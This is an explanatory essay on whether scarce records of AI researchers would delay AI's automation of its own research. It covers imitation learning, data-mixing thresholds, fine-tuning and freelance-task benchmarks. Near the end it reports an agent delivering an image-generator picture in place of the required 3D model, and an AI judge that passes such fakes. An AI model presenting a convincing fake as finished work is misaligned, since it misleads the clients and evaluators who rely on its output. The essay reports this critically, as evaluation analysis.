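# Is expert data the bottleneck? Training AI to imitate researchers and training it to imitate average people

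## The argument and where it comes from

Companies train AI systems largely on records of what people have written and done. Records of ordinary people are plentiful and may be enough to automate many jobs, but records of good AI researchers are rare and would take longer to collect. If so, AI will do a large share of ordinary work before it can take over the research that produces better AI.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, suggested this in September 2020 in a comment thread on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. OpenAI had published its language model GPT-3 four months earlier. A chart from OpenAI's paper, reproduced in the newsletter *May 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020), showed test scores rising roughly with the logarithm of the model's size, so each tenfold increase in size brought a similar gain. This raised the question of how far a system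 that only predicts human text could go. Kosoy's opening comment sketched one possible answer, an "imitation plateau", in which AI imitates people well enough to automate work but does not become much more capable than they are. The remark about researchers' data, a few sentences in a further comment, is a conjecture about another way a plateau could come about. Kosoy hedged it with "maybe" and "might" and gave no dates or probabilities.

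### Imitation learning and sideloads

Imitation learning means training a model to predict and reproduce what people did or wrote in a given situation. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the methods into two families. Behavioural cloning trains the model on situations paired with an expert's responses, so that it learns to give the same responses. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal that would make the expert's behaviour the best choice, then trains the model to pursue that goal. For example, a driving model trained by behavioural cloning copies the angle of the expert's steering wheel, while inverse reinforcement learning might infer that the expert wants to stay in the lane.

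Language models start out as cloners. Software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and training looks for the model that gives the highest probability to the tokens people actually wrote. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state an objective that amounts to

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi(w_{j,t} \mid c_j, w_{j,1}, \dots, w_{j,t-1})$$

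Here $c_j$ is the opening or prompt of the $j$-th text, $w_{j,t}$ is its $t$-th token, and $\Pi$ is the set of all models the training could end up with. There are $n$ texts of $H$ tokens each. The same formula trains a car to copy a driver if the view through the windscreen replaces the text so far and movements of the wheel replace the tokens. The match is exact, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) treats the standard pre-training of language models as behavioural cloning with a logarithmic loss. The formula gives each token the same weight whether a physicist or a schoolchild wrote it, so it matters whose records go in.

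Kosoy called a good enough imitation of a person a "sideload", a word from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*. In the novel, side-loading starts from brain scans. A review in the magazine Strange Horizons described one result, a game character with the motor skills of Iran's football captain but without his personality. Kosoy's sideloads need no scanner, because a learning algorithm builds them from records of behaviour. Like Egan's, they are incomplete. A sideload may do somebody's job while being much less complete than an upload, which in science fiction usually means a whole mind copied from a brain.

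### Why imitating a mind might be easier than mastering the world

Kosoy's reason for putting copying a human mind before building a machine that learns to act well for itself is based on realizability, a concept from learning theory. A learning algorithm chooses among a set of hypotheses, and a problem is realizable if one of those hypotheses is true. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy explained that the real world is much more complex than any model could capture, so none of a learner's hypotheses matches it, yet virtually all theoretical work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) had assumed realizability. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* adds that the world contains the learner itself, and may contain other agents more complex than the learner.

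A human mind is complicated, but much less so than the world. Kosoy argued that, with enough computing power, a learner's hypotheses could include one that fits a human mind. An algorithm that works only on realizable problems, where one of its hypotheses is correct, could then learn to imitate a person. Since people can reason about a world they cannot model fully, the imitation would learn to do so too. For example, a learner needs a decent model of the atmosphere to forecast the weather from scratch, but to imitate a forecaster it needs to predict what that person would write after looking at today's charts.

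Learning theory gives some idea of how much realizability buys. Rohatgi and colleagues restate a result of Foster's: if $\Pi$ contains the true pattern of behaviour $\pi^\star$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2(\hat{\pi}, \pi^\star) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much the model's output differs from the person's over whole texts. It is zero for a perfect match. Doubling the number of records halves the bound. If $\Pi$ does not contain $\pi^\star$, the guarantee no longer holds, and the error can grow with the length of the text even when $\Pi$ includes a model that would have done well. So the case for imitation depends on having a model big enough to approximate a person fairly well. Kosoy granted that fully emulating a brain would take an enormous amount of computing, and was counting on an imitation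 that fell short of that but was good enough in practice.

Predicting what people write can be harder than writing it, because people write down things they have just found out. A chemist who reports a boiling point has read it off a thermometer, but a model must know or guess the number. A perfect predictor of the written record would therefore have to surpass the people who wrote it. Kosoy's scenario requires only a model that reasons about as well as the person it copies, so this objection narrows the claim but does not defeat it.

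AI built this way would stay near human level for a while. Kosoy allowed for some superhuman performance, since one could run the imitation faster than a person thinks, remove the noise from its behaviour, or always simulate the person on a good day. But the algorithm would still lack whatever else general intelligence requires, and the plateau would last until somebody supplied it. One reply in the thread gave a simpler argument for a similar plateau, which was that a model that interpolates between recorded human answers has no superhuman answers to interpolate towards. According to another reply, near-human imitators could soon produce better training data than people had, and so end the plateau. Kosoy agreed that the plateau could be rather short, and that much depended on how much spare computing power there would be for running imitators. A shortage of researchers' data is interesting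 partly because it could hold AI research back even if computing power were plentiful.

### The premises

Kosoy did not set the argument out in steps. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. Capable AI comes largely from imitating records of people.
2. Records of ordinary people suffice to automate many jobs.
3. To imitate a competent AI researcher, a model needs records of competent AI researchers.
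4. Those records are scarce, because competent AI researchers are few.
5. Nothing else replaces them quickly.

Therefore AI takes over AI research later than it takes over much ordinary work.

In the comment, Kosoy states the middle three more or less openly and assumes the other two. It was natural in 2020 to assume that capable AI would learn by imitation, since GPT-3 had learned by predicting text, but that assumption is less safe now. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, credits today's reasoning models to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which is training by trial and error on tasks whose results a program can verify. If a company can train a model to do research that way, the model doesn't need a researcher to imitate.

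Even if there are few researchers, records of their work may not be scarce. A few thousand people who write constantly may leave behind more usable material than millions who never write about their work. Scarcity also depends on how much data the learner needs. A person can pick up a good deal of research skill from one supervisor, while today's language models, by Forethought's estimate, learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a human processes in a lifetime. The small number of researchers matters because training has poor sample efficiency, meaning that a model needs a great deal of data to acquire a skill, whereas the same number would be ample for a learner as efficient as a graduate student.

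The conclusion also depends on ordinary jobs having suitable records. If they lack them too, there may be no gap between those jobs and research. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most tasks in the economy there is plenty of writing about the task but no record of the steps involved in doing it. His main exception is coding, where the text people leave behind is the work itself. Since AI researchers spend much of their time on code, one could conclude that research is better supplied with data than many ordinary jobs, roughly the opposite of what Kosoy supposed.

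Reed does not draw that conclusion. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he says that AI companies will need more data to master research in the first place. Research takes many skills besides writing clean code, including designing experiments, coordinating dozens of lines of work, running enormous computing clusters, and research taste. Research taste is skill at choosing problems and experiments and at drawing conclusions from results. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies nobody has run yet. This is a stronger claim than Kosoy's. Kosoy imagined a specialised dataset that takes longer to produce, whereas on Reed's view part of the dataset does not exist, so a learner that uses data more efficiently would gain nothing from that part.

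### Longer trains of thought

In the same comment, Kosoy made a separate argument about coherence time, which is how long a train of thought must hold together for a project to succeed. Kosoy suggested that sample complexity, the number of examples a learning method needs to reach a given accuracy, might grow with coherence time.

Records of a person's work leave out some of what the person was responding to. Suppose a model learns from everything a programmer types. Some of that typing responds to a phone call, a colleague's remark or something on another screen, none of which appears in the record. These influences come from the world at large, which the model cannot represent, so they act as noise in its training data. The model needs enough examples to average out the noise and, on Kosoy's reading of the known convergence results, it needs more of them to imitate longer stretches of behaviour.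 Training on everything that enters and leaves a person's brain would avoid this problem, but nobody has such recordings. Kosoy concluded that imitators might automate many tasks that require coherence only over short periods, while AI research stayed out of reach. A further worry was that a simulated researcher who makes progress must by design go beyond what the records show, which may make the problem worse.

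The argument from coherence time doesn't depend on how many researchers there are. If half the population did AI research, a long project would still need more examples than a short task. The argument also leads to different predictions about which work will be hard to automate. If the problem is a shortage of researchers' records, expert work should be slow to automate even when each task is brief, such as judging whether an experiment is worth running. If the problem is length, those quick judgements should be automated early, and a builder's year-long project should be about as hard to automate as a researcher's.

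### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Not enough data" can mean several things, which need different remedies. Forethought uses a division that it credits to Herbie Bradley. Reed also draws on Bradley's posts about AI and data.

Data quantity means more data of the kind a company already has, such as another thousand machine-learning coding exercises of the same difficulty. Data quality means data that shows the same skills performed better. A company might have recordings of undergraduates designing experiments and want recordings of leading researchers doing it. Data coverage means data that shows skills missing from the existing data. A company could have every published paper in the field, with all the code, and still have no record of how a team chose one experiment out of ten candidates.

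Kosoy's "more specialized dataset" could mean better data or data that covers missing skills, while the argument from coherence time is about the quantity of data. More exercises of a familiar kind are fairly easy to buy. Better demonstrations require more skilled people, who are few and busy. Covering missing skills means recording work that nobody recorded before, or building tasks in which a model can practise it. Forethought regards gaps in coverage as a plausible obstacle to automating AI research, because coding data is abundant but data that demonstrates good research taste is not. The obstacle is more serious if skills learned by trial and error carry over badly to new tasks, as Forethought thinks they still do. Companies may then have to construct data for most parts of the research process.

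### Why the order matters

An AI that does AI research, unlike one that does bookkeeping, helps to make a better AI, which can then do the research better still. Eth and Davidson (2025) use empirical evidence to argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this feedback could outweigh diminishing returns and speed up AI progress considerably.

Forethought roughly estimates the speed-up at the start of the process, using AI-human parity as its milestone. This is the point at which a company's AIs alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Because people and AIs have different strengths, together they might supply the equivalent of ten times the human researchers' labour, rather than just twice. If labour accounts for about half of research progress and computing power for the rest, software progress would speed up by a factor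 of $10^{0.5}$, or about three. AI progress as a whole, which also depends on the supply of chips, would roughly double in speed. Forethought stresses that these numbers are rough, and the tenfold figure in particular is a guess.

Forethought also expects the reverse of Kosoy's order. It expects AI to match people at AI research first, then improve rapidly inside data centres, and only afterwards spread through thousands of occupations. By then, a shortage of data about those occupations would matter much less, because the automated researchers would already have found ways of learning that need no more examples than a person does. If Kosoy's order is right, automated researchers won't be available when they would be most useful. Companies would have to automate one occupation after another with methods that need a lot of data, and human researchers would still set the pace at which those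 methods improve.

The two orders would also look very different from outside. Reed describes, but doubts, a scenario in which progress happens almost wholly within data centres and takes everyone else by surprise. Under Kosoy's order, governments and workers would have lived with widespread automation for some time before AI began to speed up its own development. Transformer reports that some people expect AI to start transforming the world within months of taking over its own improvement, while sceptics think the necessary advances could take five years, twenty, or longer.

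## What a model learns from a crowd of unequal people

The text that companies already train on includes some writing by competent AI researchers, mixed in with everyone else's. Training on this mixture doesn't teach a model to write like the average author, because the model has to predict each token from the ones before it, and the text so far usually reveals a good deal about its author. If the model learned only the average, the researchers' share would count for almost nothing, and a company that wanted a model to imitate AI researchers would have to build a separate dataset.

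### Guessing who is writing

Divide the authors of the training text into types, such as novices and experts. An ideal predictor's probability for a continuation $y$ of a text $x$ is then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_i P(i \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, i)$$

Here $P(i \mid x)$ is the probability that an author of type $i$ wrote the text so far, and $P(y \mid x, i)$ is the probability that such an author would go on with $y$. This is an average over authors, but the weights change with the text. Say that experts write 0.1% of all text, and that a certain paragraph about a failed training run is 10,000 times as likely to come from an expert as from anybody else. By Bayes' rule,

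$$P(\text{expert} \mid x) = \frac{0.001 \times 10{,}000}{0.001 \times 10{,}000 + 0.999 \times 1} \approx 0.91$$

The model should therefore continue mostly as an expert would, although experts wrote only a thousandth of its training data. If an expert were 10% more likely than a beginner to write each word, and the words counted as independent evidence, 97 words would be enough to produce a factor of 10,000. A vague question that experts and beginners are equally likely to write leaves the expert's weight at 0.1%, so the model will probably continue as a beginner would.

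Real models do something like this without being told to. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter model to predict the next character in the records of 16 million online chess games. The model saw the moves but not the players' Elo ratings (the usual measure of chess strength). Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a model with random weights.

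The model's estimate of skill also affects how it plays. From the normal starting position, it won 69.6% of its games against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish. When each game began with 20 random moves, it won only 16.7%. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like the work of weak players, so the model goes on playing weakly. Adding a "skill vector" to its internal activity, pointing from weak play towards strong play, raised the figure to 43.2%, which recovered about half of the loss. The rest may come from the positions themselves, since random moves can give away a piece. The same vector barely helped from the normal starting position (72.3%), so it wasn't simply making the model better at chess.

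A designer can also tell the model how good the author is. *Allie*, the chess model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), is given both players' ratings before the first move. It has one learned token for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and blends them in proportion to the player's rating, so a player rated 1750 is represented by an equal mix of the two. Asking a chatbot to answer as a leading expert is a cruder way of doing the same thing.

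A model that plays like a beginner may still hold what it learned from stronger players. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the move a human of a given rating would make, including mistakes. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. Probes could read 172 chess concepts from its internal activity with about 96% accuracy, and accuracy hardly changed between the novice and expert settings. Retraining only the last layer, which turns internal activity into a choice of move, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%.

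That jump is a little less impressive than it looks. Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 already solved at its highest setting and used those answers as training targets. A layer retrained for one chess concept also lost much of its advantage on others. The experiment still shows that weak output is poor evidence of what a model has learned.

Mediocre writers in the data are not much of a problem in themselves, because the model can be conditioned on a skilled author. But this only helps if skilled authors displayed the relevant skill somewhere in the data, and they may not have shown how they choose experiments.

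### When errors scatter

Imitation can sometimes produce better work than anyone in the data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out one way for this to happen. If each expert is equally likely to answer each question, an exact imitator's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best of them. What makes the difference is temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest outputs. Language models usually apply it by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling:

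$$p_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model reproduces the crowd's answers in their original proportions. Near 0, it always gives the most common answer, which amounts to a majority vote. For example, if 40% of players find the best move in a chess position and the rest split evenly among six mistakes, 10% each, the model finds the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1, 73% of the time at 0.5, and always near 0.

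To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter models on games from Lichess, a free chess site, leaving out all players above a certain rating. They estimated each model's own rating from 300 games against Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95%. The models' advantage came mostly from a few positions where lowering the temperature avoided a serious blunder.

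The model with a cap of 1500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because better players' moves vary less, and in common positions they found the least variety in the 1500 dataset. They write that a 1000-rated player is like a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player is not like a noisy 2000-rated one. Stronger players miss certain moves because they don't know the ideas behind them, and taking a vote among these players won't supply those ideas. The researchers state explicitly that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

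The effect also appears outside chess. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places that no model could have read about, then had simulated experts write paragraphs about it. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong at random. After training on paragraphs by 100 such experts, GPT-2, a small language model, answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

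Good researchers differ from mediocre ones partly because they make fewer mistakes that vary from person to person. One engineer forgets to shuffle the data and another mislabels a column, but a model trained on thousands of scripts by engineers like these will tend to do neither. Ordinary records are therefore more useful here than the skill of the people who produced them would suggest. But if nearly everyone leaves out the same comparison because they believe it doesn't matter, the model will tend to leave it out too.

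### When only a few people know

Suppose 5% of writers know the answer to a technical question, 60% share one misconception, and the rest give various other wrong answers. A model that imitates them exactly is right 5% of the time. Lowering the temperature, which helped with the weak chess players, makes the model less accurate here. At 0.5 it is right less than 1% of the time, and near 0 it repeats the misconception every time.

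What can still help is knowing whom to listen to. Abreu and colleagues tested this by dividing their fictional world into 5,000 areas and giving each expert good knowledge of only some of them. They also varied how far the experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts, and with experts who mostly wrote about their own areas, the model answered almost everything correctly, even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts. Its accuracy fell as experts strayed outside their areas. For two experts $a$ and $b$, they proved that the model can outperform both only if

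$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x(a)$ is how well expert $a$ does on question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a text on $x$ comes from $a$. In other words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it.

Specialists write most of the text on, say, the proof of a convergence theorem, so a model can learn from the right people without anyone labelling them. The same may well not be true of research taste. If the people with the best judgement about experiments mostly use it in private meetings, while beginners' guides to research multiply online, the model sees many more examples of worse judgement. It may not be able to tell good judgement from bad, since a confident paragraph on choosing a project reads much the same whoever wrote it.

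Discussion does not necessarily solve the problem either. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) compared groups of deliberating AI models with their individual members. In three of its four studies, the group could not beat a member that was systematically better than the rest. In the fourth, where the models had to detect sabotage in transcripts, the best member had no significant lead over the group. Google's model, the most accurate in two of the other studies, was the least accurate at this task. A majority vote is therefore a poor way to use a real expert, but which member is the expert depends on the subject.

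A harder case is a question that no single expert can answer but two could answer together. Abreu and colleagues gave a billion-parameter model questions that joined a fact from one expert's area to a fact from another's. Simple guessing got 20% right. The model reached 34% after training on 80,000 examples that each joined facts from within a single area, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. Much research combines facts this way, so a model that has read every subfield has an advantage over people who each know one or two. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of skills that nobody in the data has.

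### When expert text is too thin

The sum at the start of this section assumed an ideal predictor that had learned how experts write. A real model has limited capacity, and it may never learn this if experts supply too small a share of its training text.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, measured how large a share of the training data a set of facts must make up before a model learns them. They mixed ordinary web text with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and varied the biographies' share of the mixture. They then tested whether the model could complete sentences stating these facts, such as a person's birthplace. A 70-million-parameter model, trained on 32 billion tokens, learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25% of the mixture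 or less. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. With a 410-million-parameter model and a larger set of biographies, accuracy rose from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share.

With the share at 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, but the model had still memorized almost none of them.

Their explanation is that a model of limited size has to spend its capacity where it reduces prediction error the most. A fact that rarely comes up reduces the total error very little. Below a certain frequency, every bit of capacity does more good on general web text, so the best thing the model can do is ignore the biographies altogether. The frequency a fact needs falls as the model's size $M$ grows:

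$$f_{\text{threshold}} \sim \frac{1}{M^{\alpha + 1}}$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly a model's error on web text falls as the model grows. Theory predicted an exponent of about 1.28 and the experiments gave 1.15, so a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. Extrapolating this a long way, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, would lower the threshold for the same biographies from 30% of the mixture to roughly 0.015%. Experts who write 0.1% of the text would be well above that. But the threshold also rises in proportion to the number of separate facts, so with ten times as many to learn it would be 0.15%, and the experts would be below it.

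These shares are realistic. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the pre-training tokens of OLMo 2, a recent family of models. However, random biographies are close to a worst case, because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help a model guess another's, and the theory assumes that the rare text has nothing in common with the rest. A research paper shares its English, its statistics and most of its code with other text, so a model that has learned those elsewhere has only the remainder left to learn. The effect isn't confined to trivia, since Gu and colleagues saw the same sudden jump when the rare material was a simple piece of reasoning, calculating the slope between two points. A model is most likely to miss knowledge that appears only in the experts' own writing.

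Companies can address this by raising the experts' share of the mixture, although too high a share makes the model worse at everything else. Gu and colleagues also found that removing some of the expert data can help. In one experiment with the 410-million-parameter model, keeping about 56% of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to 40%, because each remaining biography came up more often. Keeping 62.5% left accuracy near zero. Restating facts in a compact form worked better still, and on real Wikipedia biographies it increased the number of facts learned up to twentyfold. A model is therefore more likely to miss a small set of researchers' records in a large mixture than the set's raw size suggests, but a company that has the records can fix this fairly easily.

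### How many expert examples bring out a skill

The surest way to keep expert examples from being outweighed by other data is to train on them separately, after the model has learned from everything else. This second round of training, called fine-tuning, can need very little data.

The best-known early demonstration was *LIMA* (2023), short for "Less Is More for Alignment", which fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter model LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. The idea, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), was that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in the first round of training and needs only a few good examples to start using it well. *LIMO* (2025) and *s1* (2025) extended this idea from chat to reasoning, and *s1* chose 1,000 of 59,000 candidate questions. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter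 model on the *s1* examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips and produced a strong reasoning model. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough and 10 have worked in extreme cases.

If so few examples are enough, the model must have had most of the ability already. *Continually self-improving AI* draws this conclusion, and 26 minutes of training does seem too short to teach a model mathematics from nothing. But the conclusion may not apply to research, for two reasons. The worked solutions in *s1* came from Google's Gemini, an AI that already had the skill and could demonstrate it on demand. And a competing model trained on 800 times as many reasoning examples, and it remains open whether 1,000 could match its performance.

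*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) gives a rough indication of how much latent skill a model needs before reinforcement learning. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model received zero, one, two or four examples of a physical mechanism, such as the aliasing that distorts radar velocities, and was then trained by reinforcement learning. It learned the mechanism in 2 of 6 runs with no examples, 4 of 5 with one, 4 of 6 with two and 7 of 7 with four. There were too few runs to settle much, and the difference between having examples and having none did not meet the preregistered criterion. The researchers noticed afterwards that in all 22 runs, across two models, where examples had raised the success rate to at least 2% before reinforcement learning began, the model went on to learn the mechanism. If that pattern holds up, experts need only get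 a model to the point where it occasionally succeeds.

The quality of the demonstrations matters too, even when they all end in success. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) compared two sets of demonstrations of the same 107 tasks, all of which had passed the same automatic check. The weaker demonstrator, a model with 4 billion parameters, typically took 17 turns to finish a task, and the stronger one, with 32 billion, took four. The researchers then tested the trained models in a software environment that the demonstrations hadn't covered. Adding the weaker model's demonstrations lowered the score from 63.5 to 52.5, while adding the stronger model's raised it to 70.2. This gives some support to Kosoy's premise, because it suggests that training on mediocre researchers may make a model worse even if their experiments eventually work.

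Training a model on finished work without the reasoning behind it can also do harm. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), fine-tuning a reasoning model on chemistry examples without reasoning improved its chemistry answers but quickly suppressed its ability to produce valid reasoning. Published papers are a little like those examples, since they give the result and omit most of the thinking that led to it.

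Whether expert data is a bottleneck for AI research depends largely on whether a pretrained model already has some research taste. If it does, a thousand well-explained decisions may be enough training data, and a few dozen good researchers could probably write those in weeks, so the scarcity of such people would hardly slow anyone down. If it doesn't, a thousand examples may teach it little beyond how researchers talk. Mathematics is a favourable case because the web is full of worked solutions, so fine-tuning on researchers' recorded decisions would be a more direct test.

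### Copying someone who learns

A researcher who spends six months on a project can do things at the end that they couldn't do at the start. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems don't have it built in. By default, a language model starts each conversation with no memory of the last one.

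This suggests a limit to imitation that doesn't depend on how many experts there are. *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online proposal for building safe AI, suggests putting a group of people in a house with a computer, recording what they see and type, fitting a model to their behaviour, and then freezing the model. The model might be a very good copy of those people as they were during the recording, but it might not go on to learn what they would have learned in the following year.

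Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that a model can't learn to keep learning by imitating someone who does. A person learning a new field, or a program teaching itself a video game, changes its internal settings over and over, and each change builds on earlier ones. A language model's settings (its weights) stay fixed once training ends. To imitate the learner faithfully, the model would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the learner's settings without changing its own. Byrnes thinks language models can imitate a person today, and can also imitate the same person after a month of studying category theory, because the training data includes writing by people who know category theory. But Byrnes thinks they can't imitate the month of study itself, at least not in a way that would carry over to years spent building a field that doesn't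 exist yet.

One reply is that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person must learn too. Byrnes accepts this for an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program, since one of those programs learns the way the person does. But practical training considers only what a neural network with fixed weights can do. Byrnes thinks one such network may match a mind at a single moment, but that none can match a mind that keeps learning for months, which is another case of the realizability problem.

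To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a language model is trained on the whole record of a program teaching itself chess, from its first random moves to a rating of 2500. If the model has learned how to improve, it should be able to continue to 3500 with its weights frozen, but if it has learned only what the program knew at each stage, it should stall at around 2500.

A more practical defense of imitation is that a model can write notes. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a model working on a long problem can explain each new idea to itself in text and build on the explanation later, much as a person uses a notebook. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment, which nobody has run. Suppose a model is trained on data with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook to read while it works. Each time it produced a word, it would have to make sense of eigenvectors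 from scratch, in a limited number of processing steps, without ever having absorbed what a matrix is. It would understand its own notes no better than the textbook. The commenter thought that training could teach models to write explanations suited to their own way of reading, and that this might be enough.

The evidence from smaller systems doesn't settle the matter. Several research groups have trained networks on the learning histories of game-playing programs, and some report that the networks learned how to learn. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, one reader cited a graph in which such an imitator improved much faster than its teacher. Byrnes objected that the imitator had probably seen the teacher's later, better play, so it might have learned the good strategy rather than how to find one. The reader conceded the point about that graph, though not about all the related work. Byrnes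 suggested that a better test would be to stop the recording well before the teacher reaches its best and see whether the imitator keeps improving past that point.

If Byrnes is right, more and better records of researchers would not remove the obstacle. Imitation would supply only a starting point, and a company would still need a method for updating the model's weights as it works. The delay that Kosoy predicted might still occur, but because of a missing algorithm rather than a shortage of expert data.

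It is also unclear how much of this kind of learning AI research requires. The commenter who defended note-taking argued that the field already has well-developed concepts, and that someone who combines them well could find many improvements. Another pointed out that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out a model doing eight hours of an expert's work, since a person learns things in eight hours too. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do those eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. That reply makes the objection weaker for AI research than for inventing a new branch of mathematics. If most research projects recombine ideas that are already written down, a company could make a lot of progress with a snapshot of a good researcher, if it took a new one every few months.

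## Whether records of ordinary people are enough to automate ordinary jobs

Kosoy's second premise is that records of ordinary people are enough to automate many jobs. Ordinary people have written a vast amount online, but little of it describes what they do at work. A model can learn from the web how people talk, argue and explain things, but it can learn a job only to the extent that someone has described it there.

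### What two jobs leave behind

A model learning to do the work of a bookkeeper at a small building firm can learn double entry and how to treat a van bought on credit from the web, which has accounting textbooks, tax guidance and thousands of forum threads about spreadsheets. The firm's invoices, ledgers and emails are on its own computers, which an AI company can't normally access. Even these records leave out much of what the bookkeeper does. If the bookkeeper holds back a payment because the amount looks odd, rings the site foreman and learns that half the bricks never arrived, the ledger shows only that the firm paid two weeks late.

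Software that recorded the bookkeeper's screen would capture the pause and the search through old orders but miss the phone call. The call is an example of the noise in Kosoy's argument about coherence time.

A plumber who replaces a boiler leaves even less of a record. The invoice lists a boiler, some fittings and six hours' labour. Manufacturers publish manuals, and plumbers post videos and answer questions about banging pipes. A model can learn from these which part to suspect and what order to work in. But a video doesn't show how hard the plumber turns the wrench. A plumber who feels a thread start to slip stops before it strips, and hardly anyone has recorded the forces involved.

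Companies could collect much of the missing data for office jobs by recording workers' screens, as Meta has done with its own staff. For manual jobs, they would have to put cameras and force sensors on people or have people steer robots by hand, which costs far more per hour of work recorded.

There is little support for premise 2 if it means that what average people write online is enough by itself. GPT-3 learned from that kind of text and automated few jobs. Since then, companies have added expert examples and training by trial and error, so a good score on ordinary work today results from the whole mixture. Such a score can show that automating ordinary jobs is feasible, but not that ordinary people's records made it feasible.

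### Freelance projects and office tasks

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test AI on real freelance commissions, including 3D models, floor plans, animations, data analysis and web apps. According to *Remote Labor Index*, a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, the test has 240 projects from 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000. That comes to about 25 hours and $580 per project, or $23 an hour, so the test compares AI with ordinary freelancers. Human evaluators compare each AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

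| Model | Date | Score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | late 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The scores up to July come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November scores come from Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The best score has doubled about every three months. Better models explain only part of this increase. By July the testers were giving each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. They capped spending at $50 per project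 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, both well below the average freelancer's fee.

A client would often notice the failures only on a second look. In July, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models had, but the prongs were crudely rounded. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

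The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, hoping to replace the human ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which today's models do badly. These errors make it harder to make up for missing records with trial and error, because a company that trained a model on this judge's verdicts would reward convincing fakes.

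AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took people longer. Models couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. This is weak evidence against Kosoy's argument from coherence time, although a 25-hour commission is short compared with a research project that lasts months.

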